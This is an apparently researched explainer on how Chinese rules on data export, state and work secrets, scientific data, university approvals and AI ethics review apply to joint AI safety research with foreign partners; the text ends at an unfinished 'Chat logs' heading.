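# How China's data-export, security review and publication rules limit joint AI research

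## What a joint AI safety project sends abroad and who regulates it in China

Chinese law limits what a researcher in China may send to a partner abroad. The limits come from separately developed sets of rules on state secrets, personal and other data, technology exports, undisclosed software flaws, and what universities may agree to and publish. These rules apply to AI safety research, the study of how AI systems fail or do harm and how to prevent it, much as they apply to medicine or geology. A joint study by Chinese and foreign teams can fall under one or more sets of rules, though some of its material may fall under none.

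### What passes between the partners

Two teams testing how easily people can talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice need test questions and perhaps some of the developer's training data. They may also want real user conversations, which are more revealing than invented ones. They pay people to score the chatbot's answers, which produces a file of human ratings and usually some record of who gave them. Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails, adds hostile prompts and the model's outputs in response.

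A partner who wants to study the inside of the model needs its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Partners also share code, either with the weights or separately. Their work may uncover a flaw in the software around the model that its maker does not yet know about. They exchange draft papers for months, and researchers travel with their laptops and their knowledge of the work.

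Outputs are easy to overlook in this list because a machine produced them. In *Balancing openness and control*, an Atlantic Council brief on Chinese health data, Thibaut (2026) notes that medical AI systems often involve user inputs, usage logs and outputs that derive from protected medical records. A model's answer that repeats part of a patient's record needs the same care as the record.

### Six legal categories

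The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data broadly, as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), an English translation from a Stanford project. Weights, code and a handwritten lab notebook all qualify. The export rules are much narrower. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, said in April 2025 that they do not apply to all data, as reported in *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025) by Global Times, a state media outlet. Whether the rules cover a file depends on the class of data it falls into.

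**Personal information** is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a chat log tied to a phone number. The definition comes from the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021 and available in English as DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It excludes anonymised information, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can single out a person from it and nobody can reverse the process. If a team replaces user names with code numbers and keeps the key, its logs are only "de-identified" and remain personal information. Free text is harder to anonymise because someone who mentions an employer, a street and an illness in one conversation may be identifiable even without a name.

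**Sensitive personal information** is personal information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The PIPL lists biometric, religious, medical, financial and location data, along with all personal information about children under 14. Examples include a conversation in which an identifiable user describes a diagnosis to a chatbot, a paid rater's bank account number, and a 12-year-old's homework questions if the log identifies the child.

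**Important data** concerns harm to the country more than to a person. A 2024 regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, defines it as data of a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaks, alters or misuses it (translated in Sabio, 2024, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*). Official lists for particular sectors add detail to this abstract definition. For example, the Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) lists data that needs official clearance before export from the city's pilot zones. It includes street imagery that is taken from vehicles and reveals military zones or other sensitive sites. A dataset of driving footage for testing a self-driving model could easily contain such imagery.

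**Core data** is the class above important data. The Data Security Law defines it as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests, and requires stricter management of it. Detailed operating records of the national power grid, collected to train a model that balances the load, would plausibly qualify.

**State secrets** are an older category than any of these data classes. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, defines them as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. LexisNexis' English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), includes science and technology among the fields covered and gives three levels: top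 secret, secret and confidential. The classified results of red-teaming a model built for the armed forces would be an example. The revision kept the original definition, which *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024) describes as covering a broad range of topics.

**Work secrets** are the vaguest of the six. They are unclassified matters whose leak would have an "adverse impact", as NBC Chicago reported when the revised law appeared. One example might be an internal ministry plan for testing chatbots that an official shares with an academic adviser. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* traces the idea to the Civil Servant Law of 2005 and interprets the new article as aimed mainly at government agencies and related entities, not at businesses or the general public. But Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told NBC Chicago that individual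 departments might be overzealous in labelling matters as work secrets. Even if only agencies and related bodies apply the label, a professor at a public university who advises a ministry may well hold material labelled this way.

Model weights are hard to classify under this scheme, and neither the PIPL nor the Data Security Law mentions them. They are data in the broadest sense, but whether they are personal information presumably depends on whether someone can extract a real person's details from them. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data.

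### When data counts as exported

Data export includes both sending a file abroad and letting someone abroad open a file kept in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) set out both forms in *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, its press answers on the rules it issued in 2022 for reviewing exports. The first form is transferring or storing abroad data collected or generated by operations in China. The second is keeping such data in China while organisations or individuals abroad can access it or call it up.

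The Cyberspace Administration of China's *个人信息出境标准合同备案指南（第二版）*, a later guide to filing the contract template that exporters use for smaller transfers, gives more detail on personal information. It treats data stored in China as exported if people abroad can query, retrieve, download or export it, so a login that nobody has used yet may already count. The PIPL also applies directly to foreign organisations that handle information about people in China to offer them a product or service or to analyse their behaviour, and the guide counts this as export even if no Chinese institution sends anything. A foreign lab that recruits testers in China through its own website and studies what they type could be in that position.

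Under the CAC's definition, a Chinese university that keeps chat logs on its own server and gives a foreign co-author a password has exported the logs. Thibaut recommends that firms invest in arrangements such as trusted research environments, which are secure systems where outsiders analyse data without taking a copy. These reduce the risk of leaks, but the definition still seems to apply if the outsider is in another country and can see individual records. The situation looks different if the Chinese team runs the foreign team's code itself and sends back only aggregate results, because a failure rate across 10,000 conversations identifies nobody.

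The relevant border is mainland China's. DigiChina's translators note that the territory named in the Data Security Law is generally thought to exclude Hong Kong and Macao. On that reading, sending data from the mainland to a co-author at a Hong Kong university counts as sending it abroad.

When two parties jointly decide why and how to use personal information, the PIPL requires them to agree on each side's rights and duties, and makes them jointly liable if they harm the people concerned. This will often apply to research partners who design a study together, so the recipient of the data can be liable as well as the sender.

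### Who governs what

The CAC is the lead regulator for data. It coordinates the work of other departments and runs the security assessment that some exports must pass before they take place. Under the Data Security Law, regions and the departments in charge of each sector draw up their own catalogues of important data, so the CAC does not decide alone what counts. The sectors listed in the law include health, transport, education and technology. The police and the state security authorities also supervise data within their own remits. A single sector can therefore have many regulators. For transfers of health data abroad, Thibaut counts the CAC, the National Health Commission, institutional ethics committees, and sectoral and provincial authorities among the governing bodies.

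The commerce and science ministries keep the technology export catalogue, a list of technologies that nobody may export or that need a licence. These controls are the ones most likely to affect an AI project's weights, code and technical know-how, and they can apply on top of the data rules. *China’s specific regulatory framework on data* (2021), a guide for European research partners from the EU R&I Knowledge Network on China, explains that the Export Control Law of 2020 extends to technical information and other data. The Shanghai Pilot Free Trade Zone's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025), which lists data exports that need official clearance, refers exporters to the Export Control Law and the Foreign Trade Law when an export includes technical material on controlled items or falls under the rules on technology exports. Clearance from the CAC would not replace a licence from the commerce ministry.

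Secrets fall under a third authority, which China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) calls the National Administration of State Secrets Protection. It sets the scope of state secrets, alone or with other central bodies, and has local counterparts down to county level. Under both the Data Security Law and the 2024 regulation, data involving state secrets is subject to the secrecy rules, and the regulation also applies those rules to data involving work secrets. Following the ordinary data-export procedures therefore does not authorize the release of a secret.

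Undisclosed software flaws have had rules of their own since 2021, which the industry ministry issued together with the CAC and the police ministry.

The remaining regulators are the Ministry of Education, which oversees universities and their foreign cooperation, and the university itself. The State Secrets Law requires institutions that hold state secrets to put a dedicated office or a named person in charge of protecting them. The university also approves agreements with foreign partners and checks papers before they are released. In practice, the first person to decide on a researcher's request is usually a university administrator, who may never have read the CAC's rules closely and has little to gain from approving it.

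### Laws, regulations, measures, standards and drafts

These texts differ in legal force. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes *laws*. These include the PIPL, the Data Security Law, the State Secrets Law and the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law* (2025) is a translation of the amended version of the last of these. The State Council issues *administrative regulations*, which the premier signs. The 2024 regulation on network data is an administrative regulation and takes precedence over the CAC's own rules, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes.

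*Measures* are issued by a ministry or a body of similar standing, and they are binding but must stay within the laws above them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted its measures on the security assessment, *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), at one of its own meetings, and its director signed them.

A *national standard* is a technical document. Many standards are only recommendations, and ignoring one of these is not in itself an offence. DigiChina's *China's Personal Information Security Specification* (2019) translates a well-known recommended standard, which gives detailed guidelines on consent and on collecting, using and sharing personal information. The CAC's contract template refers exporters to this standard when they describe the types of data they are sending, so in practice they can hardly avoid using it.

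Chinese regulators often publish drafts for comment. These drafts are not binding, and what follows is hard to predict. The State Council's regulation on network data began as a consultation text, DigiChina's *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2021), and took almost three years to become final. A guide to exporting car data took less time. The draft was the Ministry of Transport's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), and eight departments issued the final version on 30 January 2026.

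The car guide also shows why a low-ranking text can matter more to a researcher than the law above it. Chinese laws are broad and, according to the EU R&I Knowledge Network on China, relatively unspecific, so lower-level rules have to supply the details. Until those rules are issued, people tend to guess cautiously at what the law requires. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *行稳致远*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that earlier rules for cars defined some types of important data by their nature alone, with no numerical thresholds. Companies then found it hard to lawfully export even data with little bearing on national security, however good their business reasons. The new guide added more detailed criteria and exemptions.

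For the items in a typical safety study, the regimes line up roughly as follows.

| Item | Rules that may apply | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test datasets | PIPL if they concern people; Data Security Law if they contain important or core data | CAC, sector ministries |
| User conversations | PIPL, often as sensitive personal information | CAC |
| Human ratings | PIPL if the records identify the raters | CAC |
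| Red-teaming prompts | Often none; secrecy rules if the target system is classified | University, secrecy administration |
| Model outputs | The rules for whatever protected data they reproduce | CAC |
| Model weights | Technology export catalogue; possibly PIPL if personal details are recoverable | Commerce and science ministries |
| Code | Technology export catalogue | Commerce and science ministries |
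| Undisclosed software flaws | The 2021 rules on security flaws | Industry ministry, CAC |
| Draft papers | Secrecy rules and the university's own checks | University, secrecy administration |
| Travelling researchers | University approval; technology export rules for know-how they pass on | University, commerce ministry |

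## The older rules: secrecy review, university approval and the 2018 scientific data measures

Chinese universities checked papers for state secrets and approved contacts with foreigners long before the data laws of 2021, and they still do. These older controls depend less on the class of data than on who employs the researcher, who paid for the work and where the results are going. A project that involves no personal information or important data can be unaffected by the data-export rules and still wait a month or more for a university office's approval.

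### When a research result becomes a secret

China's science ministry and national secrecy authority issued the national rules on research secrecy, the *科学技术保密规定*, in 2015 to replace a 1995 version. Officials must classify a scientific matter if leaking it could weaken defence or policing, reduce China's competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term economic and social development, or harm the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations. Read literally, the competitiveness test could cover much ordinary AI research. The two authorities draw up a separate, more detailed list of what counts as secret.

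The provisions also bar officials from classifying anything already public in China or abroad, anything they cannot effectively confine to a limited group, or anything that is neither internationally competitive nor relevant to defence or policing. For example, a prompt that makes chatbots ignore their safety training cannot become a state secret if it is already circulating online, but an unpublished one that works on a military system could.

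Classification requires a formal decision. An institution's head, or a classification officer the head appoints, sets the level of secrecy, how long it lasts, which points need protecting and who may know them. Institutions without the power to classify refer the matter to a higher authority. Researchers who think they have produced something that qualifies must protect it before seeking a decision, so its release can be held up before anyone has classified it.

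On paper, even a classified result can lawfully go to a foreign partner. The partner must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the approval required rises with the level of classification. A provincial or central department can release "confidential" material, but only a central department can release "secret" material. "Top secret" material in principle stays in China, and any exception needs the science ministry's approval as well. A classified project also cannot normally employ anyone from outside the mainland. An academic AI collaboration seems unlikely to survive these restrictions. The provisions do, however, bar an institution from holding an unpublishable result against its author when it decides on prizes and promotions.

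The provisions are much less detailed for unclassified work. They require a secrecy review before people with access to secrets or institutions running classified projects publish. They also tell institutions that handle science secrets to review foreign exchanges and public releases strictly. They don't prescribe a form, deadline or list of signatures, and universities have written those parts themselves.

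### A paper's route through secrecy review

At Beijing Institute of Technology, the first author starts the secrecy review. The university's secrecy office set out the steps in a September 2025 guide, *公开发表著作和论文保密审查备案流程*. The author fills in a paper form and takes it to their own unit's classification officer for approval. They then scan the form, log on to a university website and enter the title, all the authors, the place of publication and the officer's name. They upload the scan and the full text for the secrecy office to review. Once the system shows the review as complete, the author can download a numbered, watermarked certificate after midnight that day.

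The guide sets no deadline for either approval. Both could come quickly if the reviewers are available, but an author with a conference deadline cannot require a decision by then.

According to a 2020 office guide from the aerospace college at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, authors submit applications for journal articles online but must apply in person for papers going to conferences abroad. For a conference paper, the author takes two copies of a form and one copy of the manuscript to the college's research and secrecy office. The office keeps one form, and the author takes the other and the manuscript to the university's secrecy department. These extra steps apply because of the paper's destination, regardless of its authors' nationality.

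Staff at the Nanjing college can apply for research money from the army, navy and air force, so its procedures may well be stricter than those of an ordinary university.

The Beijing guide has no checklist of what the officer should look for. Chinese journals give a better idea, because some ask for proof of the review. The *Journal of Radars* (2024) gives its authors a certificate that covers text, figures, data, algorithms and even publicity material. The secrecy office of the first author's institution stamps it to confirm that none of this is classified. For an AI paper, the certificate would also cover the code and test data released with the paper. The person who signs is vouching for a lot of material, some of which they may not be able to read.

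These documents add few requirements for papers with a foreign co-author. The Beijing guide requires the author to list everyone, allows outsiders to leave the staff-number box empty, and adds no further step for foreigners. A separate pre-submission form from Beijing Institute of Technology (2026) covers research integrity, not secrecy. It has a space for every author to sign to confirm that they agree to the submission and the order of names. The supervisor then signs that the paper is good enough to send. A foreign co-author would presumably have to sign too, which would be a minor inconvenience.

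These reviews are harder to arrange when the first author is a foreigner. The Beijing procedure is written for first authors who have a classification officer to go to. Another Chinese journal, *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, asks for the stamp of the secrecy department at the first author's main institution, and a university in Toronto has no such department. The journal accepts an undertaking signed by all the authors if they have not yet been through the review, but the Chinese co-author's university may still expect to see the paper.

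Secrecy review also comes only when a paper is ready to publish, and by then a foreign co-author has usually been reading drafts for months. The 2015 provisions forbid anyone to send science secrets over the internet or mention them in private correspondence, and they bar such secrets from open joint research. If the reviewer decides that a passage is secret, the researcher has already sent it abroad. A careful researcher would ask the classification officer about the topic before the collaboration begins, but the published procedures for papers provide no way to do so.

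### Agreements, visitors, meetings and travel

The secrecy check also covers the agreement that usually begins a joint project. At the Nanjing aerospace college, every technical contract needs a classification form, even if the work is entirely open. The college office reads the clauses on confidentiality, quality and breach, the vice-dean for research signs, and the documents then go to the university's research service centre. Other universities centralise the secrecy check. At Northwest A&F University, an agricultural university, the secrecy committee clears foreign exchanges and publicity. Each university has its own arrangements for meeting a national duty, so a partner's experience with one may not apply to another.

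The rules for visitors often concern funding. Harbin Institute of Technology will fund a short visit by a foreign expert if the host applies online at least a month ahead. The visitor should be a full professor, or at least an associate professor or equivalent from a well-known European or American institution, and should mainly give public lectures of at least 90 minutes. A junior engineer from an AI company would not qualify, however useful to the project. These are conditions for a grant, so the host could still look for other funding.

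Meetings held in China need much more time. Tsinghua University counts any conference, forum or seminar on the mainland as international if it has participants from two or more countries, not counting Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. By that definition, a 20-person workshop with one British speaker is international. The organiser's request goes through the department's staff and its head, then the university's international office, then a higher authority outside the university. Some requests also need a risk assessment or the agreement of other offices. No part of the university may promise to host the event until the reply arrives.

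Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu requires organisers of an international conference to give notice the previous autumn and then apply four months ahead, or five months ahead for a major conference. Once the university agrees, the organisers enter the details on a platform run for the Ministry of Education, which gives the final approval. Both universities define a major conference as one with 300 foreign guests or 800 people in total in science and technology, or 100 foreign guests or 400 people in total in the humanities and social sciences. The identical thresholds suggest a national rule, but each university decides which internal signatures are needed and probably sets its own exact lead times.

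The field also matters for conferences at Southwest Jiaotong, which makes organisers of social science conferences register them in its system for ideological and political work but exempts natural science. A meeting on the mathematics of neural networks would be exempt, but one on AI governance might not be, and many AI safety workshops cover both subjects.

Peking University collects plans for the following year's conferences each September and opens a second window in March for ordinary events in the second half of the year. Its application form has sections for the budget, the programme, the main participants and an explanation concerning Taiwan. Academics abroad who are used to arranging a workshop in six weeks will find this slow, and a dean cannot waive the ministry's part of the process.

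Rules on official staff trips abroad also combine national requirements with university detail. Harbin Engineering University (2021) bases its cost rules for these trips on spending rules from the finance and foreign ministries, and on 2016 guidance from the central Party and government offices about trips by teaching and research staff. The university adds that its finance office approves the budget and its international office checks the spending against the approved purpose of the trip.

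Beihang University (2025) asks students at its innovation institute in Hangzhou who are travelling abroad to give at least a month's notice and provide a signed invitation from every organisation they will visit. Each letter must give the dates, place and purpose of the visit, describe the work and state who is paying. If the host is paying, the letter must also state the amount or what it covers. Letters must come from the destination country, so one from a foreign company's Beijing office does not qualify. These requirements are separate from the 2026 exit rules.

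### What the 2018 measures do with research data

The State Council's *Measures for the Management of Scientific Data*, issued in March 2018, cover the data behind a paper, whereas secrecy review covers what the paper reveals. The measures apply to data that researchers collect, produce or process with money from government budgets. This includes original and derived data from basic research, applied research and development, so conversations, human ratings and test results from a state-funded AI project would all count. It is unclear whether a trained model is itself "derived data."

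The main duty of an institution leading a state-funded project is to deposit the project's data with a designated scientific data centre, for which it receives a certificate. Funding bodies must set up a way for institutions to deposit the data before the final inspection that closes a project, and data produced after the inspection must be deposited too. A manager who finds that a team has not submitted its data can order it to do so, criticise it publicly or discipline those responsible.

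A separate rule covers papers in foreign journals. If a paper uses state-funded data and the journal requires the author to submit that data, the author must give it to their own institution for "unified management" before the paper is published. People often describe the deadline as earlier, before the journal receives anything. On its face, the article requires the author only to leave a copy with the institution, not to get its consent.

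The 2018 measures require approval before data goes abroad only if the data involves state secrets. The institution must then state what data the foreign partner will use, how much of it and why, get permission from the department above it, and sign a confidentiality agreement with the user. For all other data provided to outsiders, institutions must set up a "security and secrecy review". The measures do not specify how strict this review must be or how long it may take, so one university could meet the requirement with a tick-box form while another could send every dataset to a committee.

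The measures were also meant to open up Chinese research data. State-funded data should be open by default, and institutions have to publish catalogues of what they hold. Institutions may not openly share data involving state secrets, national security, the public interest, trade secrets or personal privacy. If they need to release some of it, they must check the purpose and the user's credentials and limit who has access. Because "the public interest" could cover nearly anything, a cautious administrator has wide discretion to refuse.

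### The fear of trapped data

The measures alarmed many journalists. *Scientific Data Could Be Trapped in China Under New Rules*, a Caixin Global opinion piece by Henry Chen, a partner at the law firm Dentons in Shanghai, describes articles warning of a new "Great Wall" around data. Some commentators believed foreign-invested institutions would need government approval to send their own data home. Others saw the measures as retaliation for President Trump's trade policy.

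Chen replied that the measures apply only to government-funded activities, so if Tesla paid for its own research centre in Shanghai, it could send the centre's data to the United States, subject to the Cybersecurity Law and some other laws. That seems right, but Chen did not discuss one exception. Privately funded data that involves state secrets, national security or the public interest must also be submitted under the relevant rules. The EU R&I Knowledge Network on China pointed out that a company might have to hand over trade secrets as a result. For other privately funded data, the measures only encourage deposit.

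Chen was less reassuring about universities, thinking that because the state owns almost all of them, a university's participation would be enough for the measures to apply to a project. This goes further than the text, which covers activities supported by a government budget, regardless of who owns the participants. A company paying the full cost of a study could argue that the measures do not apply. The counterargument would be that the state pays the professor's salary and bought the servers. In practice, the university's lawyers are likely to decide whether the measures apply, and they have good reason to be cautious.

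Local practice makes the boundary harder to predict. The British Council's *China issues regulations for sharing and management of scientific data* (2018) noted that the responsible authority might be national, provincial or institutional, depending on the funding, and that each would interpret the rules separately. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), for example, has its own data rules, which cover state-funded work by its institutes and say that data from other funding may be handled in the same way. The EU network raised the possibility that the measures also cover data produced outside China if it enters the country through a mechanism the Chinese government finances. A European lab contributing its own dataset to a state-funded joint project should find out whether the measures apply before sending it.

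According to the same network, China's science ministry said it wanted state-funded data to be archived in a Chinese data centre before leaving the country, and did not want to stop the data from leaving. The text of the measures mostly supports this. Foreign partners do not have to delete their copies when one is deposited in China, so most of the data is not trapped there.

Foreign partners arguably had more reason to worry about where the Chinese copy might go. The measures require institutions to provide data free of charge for government decisions, public safety and national defence construction, among other purposes, and refer to easing the sharing of data between military and civilian users. A safety team that is happy to publish its failure rates may be reluctant to share a collection of prompts that reliably get dangerous answers out of a model.

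The requirement to deposit data has since become routine in at least some places. In January 2026 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于开展2026年度上海市科学数据资源调查工作的通知* (2026) described a system already in full operation for projects the city funds, in which a team must deposit its data before its project can pass final inspection and close. The commission was also surveying the data held by universities, institutes and companies, with the stated aim of speeding up the use of AI in science. The survey records what data exists and does not itself require anyone to hand it over.

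### Work secrets after 2024

The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, is the first version of that law to cover work secrets, which are unclassified matters whose leak could still do harm. Universities had been using similar categories for years. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2016) called its exam papers "work secrets" of the university, chose its library to print them and made the printer sign a confidentiality agreement with the secrecy office. Northwest A&F has a category of "internal matters", which are not state secrets but are temporarily unsuitable for release.

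East China Normal University lets students apply to have a thesis classed as "internal" and kept closed if they hope to patent the results or if a company sponsor insists on confidentiality. They have to apply when they propose the thesis, and the university does not accept later requests. This class protects commercial interests more than the state's, so a document stamped "internal" is not necessarily a work secret under the 2024 law.

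The practice predates the revision, but the revision gave cautious officials a national law to cite when withholding unclassified material. Work secrets are also an established category in other legislation. The Statistics Law, as quoted in a National Data Administration (2025) survey document, bars statisticians from leaking state secrets, work secrets, commercial secrets and personal information.

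A hidden test set is the closest thing in AI research to an exam paper. A ministry might ask a university to help write the questions it will use to evaluate chatbots. If the questions leaked, developers could train their models on the answers, so the ministry could reasonably call them a work secret. The university's researchers could not then share them with a foreign co-author, even though none of the material is classified and each question might be harmless on its own. The limits on what officials may classify in science would not help the researchers, because those limits apply only to state secrets.

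### Ethics review of AI projects since April 2026

The newest university check is an ethics review of the project itself, before it begins. On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued measures on the ethics review of AI research, with immediate effect. The measures, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities that do AI research must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A university without a suitable committee can send its projects to an outside service centre.

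The project leader submits a research plan with the participating institutions' legal documents and details of the staff, funding sources, algorithms, data sources and testing methods. The leader also submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. At least five members must attend the committee's meeting, where they consider human well-being, fairness, whether people can control the system, transparency, accountability and privacy. The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve it, reject it or require changes, but can take longer over complicated cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal.

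Projects no riskier than everyday life can take a shorter route, with as few as two members reviewing them. Riskier ones may need a second review by government-appointed experts, which takes up to another 30 days. The list for this second review has three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise people;
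- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

All three entries concern *developing* such systems. A team that measures how persuasive an existing chatbot is would probably need only the ordinary review. If the team trains a more persuasive model to study the danger, the work looks much more like the second entry. A project may be exempt from the second review if it already needs registration or approval under the rules on generative AI or recommendation algorithms, provided that process covers ethics.

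The application will reveal any foreign partners and funding, although the measures do not single out foreign partners. Collaborating institutions may recognise each other's reviews, and the lead institution applies for any second review. The measures do not make clear whether a Chinese committee may accept a decision by a foreign university's ethics board. Foreign teams should probably plan for a review in each country rather than rely on recognition.

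After approval, the committee reviews the project at least every 12 months, or every six if it is on the list. Project leaders must promptly report changes in ethical risk, and the committee can suspend or stop the work. This is awkward for red-teaming, where the purpose is to find unexpected dangers. A team that discovers its model will help plan an attack may have to tell its committee before continuing.

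## The data laws of 2021 and the security assessment for sending data abroad

The 2018 measures mainly cover data produced with government funding. The two data laws of 2021 apply regardless of who funded the data, so a privately funded AI lab in Shanghai must follow them just as a state university must. The Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, mainly aims to prevent harm to the country. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) followed two months later to protect the people the data describes. Neither law has a general exemption for scientific research.

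### What the Data Security Law requires

Most AI research data probably falls outside the stricter parts of the Data Security Law, because it is neither important data nor core data. Article 27, in DigiChina's translation, still requires anyone who handles data to run a security management system, train staff and take technical precautions. An institution that holds important data must also name the people responsible for its security, and article 30 requires it to assess the risks periodically and report to the authorities. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* describes how new measures, in force since 20 August 2026, set practical rules for this reporting duty.

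Under Article 31, the Cybersecurity Law governs exports of important data by operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and large telecoms networks. The CAC and other departments write the rules for everyone else. Regulators can fine an institution that breaks those rules 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more, and can also fine the responsible staff.

Article 24 of the law also allows the state to conduct a national security review of any data activity that may affect national security, whatever the class of data, and the decision is final. In principle, officials could use such a review to stop a joint project whose files contain no important data.

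### Legal grounds and consent

A university or company needs a legal ground to use personal information even if nothing leaves the country. Article 13 of the PIPL, in Creemers and Webster's 2021 translation, lists seven:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person, or staff management under lawful labour rules;
- a duty set by law;
- a public health emergency, or an urgent threat to someone's life, health or property;
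- news reporting and similar work in the public interest;
- information that is already lawfully public;
- other grounds in laws or administrative regulations.

The PIPL doesn't list research among its legal grounds for handling personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations rely on their "legitimate interests" in some cases, but the PIPL does not. A team that wants to study real chatbot conversations will therefore usually need the users' consent. The contract ground could cover the bank details of people paid to score answers, since the team needs those details to pay them. It would be harder to use that ground to send a foreign partner the raters' ages and home provinces for a study of why they disagree.

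A state university that argues research is one of its legal duties could bring itself under the rules for state bodies, because article 37 extends those rules to organisations that the law authorises to manage public affairs. Article 36 requires state bodies to store personal information on the mainland and pass a security assessment before exporting any amount of it.

Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit, and article 14 requires new consent if the purpose, the method or the type of information changes. Someone who let a company store their chats to run its service has not agreed to a study of how the chatbot handles suicidal users. People can also withdraw consent. Work already done stays lawful, but article 47 then requires deletion of the data or, if that is technically hard, an end to all use except secure storage. A foreign partner would therefore need to be able to find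 any one user's conversations in its own copies. It is much less clear how this applies to a model already trained on those conversations.

Article 39 sets further requirements for exports. The exporter must tell each person the foreign recipient's name and contact details, what information it will receive, what it will do with that information, and how to exercise their rights against it. The exporter must also obtain separate consent, which people usually take to mean agreement to that particular act rather than to a long set of general terms. A form that names one British university wouldn't cover a Canadian lab that joined the project later. The law also requires separate consent for handling sensitive information, passing data to another organisation that will decide how to use it, and publishing personal information.

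Article 13 says that handlers relying on one of the other six grounds do not need consent, and a lawyer could argue that this removes the need for separate consent to export too. Handlers would still have to inform people. According to Conventus Law, a legal publication, official inspections of apps have found companies that neither told users about transfers abroad nor obtained separate consent.

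For children under 14, a parent or guardian must consent. Loughborough University's *Data collecting in China*, a blog post for researchers, notes that the equivalent age in the UK is 13, so a consent form designed there may not require a guardian's signature for Chinese 13-year-olds. In December 2025 the CAC told organisations that handle minors' information, including that of older teenagers, to submit a compliance audit report by 31 January each year, as Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity* explains.

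Article 55 of the PIPL requires an institution to carry out its own impact assessment before exporting any personal information. The assessment covers whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how the transfer could affect people, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The institution must keep the report for at least three years. The article sets no minimum amount of data, so even 50 interview transcripts need an assessment. Much of the assessment overlaps with the ethics review described above, but an ethics committee's approval doesn't replace it under the PIPL.

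### Posts that are already public

AI researchers often build test sets from public posts, and the PIPL makes this easier than using private chats. Article 27 lets an organisation make "reasonable scope" use of information that people have published themselves or that someone else has lawfully published. The person can refuse, and the organisation needs their consent if the use would have a major influence on them. Leaked databases don't qualify, because nobody published them lawfully.

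Testing whether a chatbot can recognise abuse in 5,000 public posts would probably fall within the law's "reasonable scope". Using the same posts to predict each user's political views or mental health is much more likely to need consent. The law does not define "reasonable scope", so a university's lawyers have to judge the cases in between.

Personal information is still personal information after it becomes public. Article 27 loosens the rules on using such information but does not mention exports, and the articles on exports make no exception for it. A Chinese team that sends a foreign partner a file of posts with users' names attached may therefore still need one of the export routes below, and a way to notify thousands of people it does not know. Article 17 makes notification slightly easier by allowing organisations to give notice through published rules. If the foreign partner collects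 the posts itself to analyse people in China, article 53 requires it to appoint a representative there.

### When data stops being personal

Anonymising the data would take it outside the PIPL and its export requirements. Under Article 73, data is anonymised only if processing makes it impossible to identify a specific person and impossible to restore the information. De-identified data need not meet these conditions.

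Organisations have rarely managed to use the exemption. Xu Ke, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a "zombie" clause in *复活僵尸法条* (2024). Companies fear that their anonymisation methods will fail the test or ruin the data, while regulators fear that companies will use anonymisation to escape supervision. In *个人信息匿名化的理论基础与制度建构* (2024), Zhao Jingwu blames the two conditions themselves. Zhao would treat information as impossible to restore if restoring it would be far more difficult and time-consuming than an ordinary party would accept.

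Xu treats identifying and restoring as separate tests. Identifying means matching information to one real person, while restoring means undoing the processing to recover the original. Recovering an unimportant fragment doesn't count as restoring. For example, recovering the first three digits of a Chinese mobile number would show only the network, but recovering the other eight would count.

The main dispute is over who must be unable to identify the person, which the PIPL doesn't specify. It could be anyone, a motivated intruder, the organisation providing the data or the one receiving it. Xu favours the recipient, considering only legal means that are reasonably likely to be used, and points to a Chinese guide on internet advertising that uses the same test. The choice matters for a joint project in which the Beijing team replaces names with codes and keeps the key. The file remains personal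 information everywhere on the strictest reading, but on Xu's it could be anonymous in the hands of a London partner who has no realistic way to get the key.

Regulators have been trying to write a workable standard for anonymisation. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records a consultation on a draft national standard from August to October 2025. Mok's *Guidelines and Evaluation Methods for Anonymization of Personal Information* (2025) reports that the draft requires irreversibility and an extremely low risk of re-identification. A separate draft guide, which Bird & Bird summarise, requires that nobody can single out a person, link their records or infer facts about them. Xu had already warned that an earlier draft, which required the risk to be close to zero, could become another rule with no practical effect. In October 2026 Shanghai was still only exploring pilots for anonymising financial,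 commercial and health information, according to National Business Daily.

#### Chat logs

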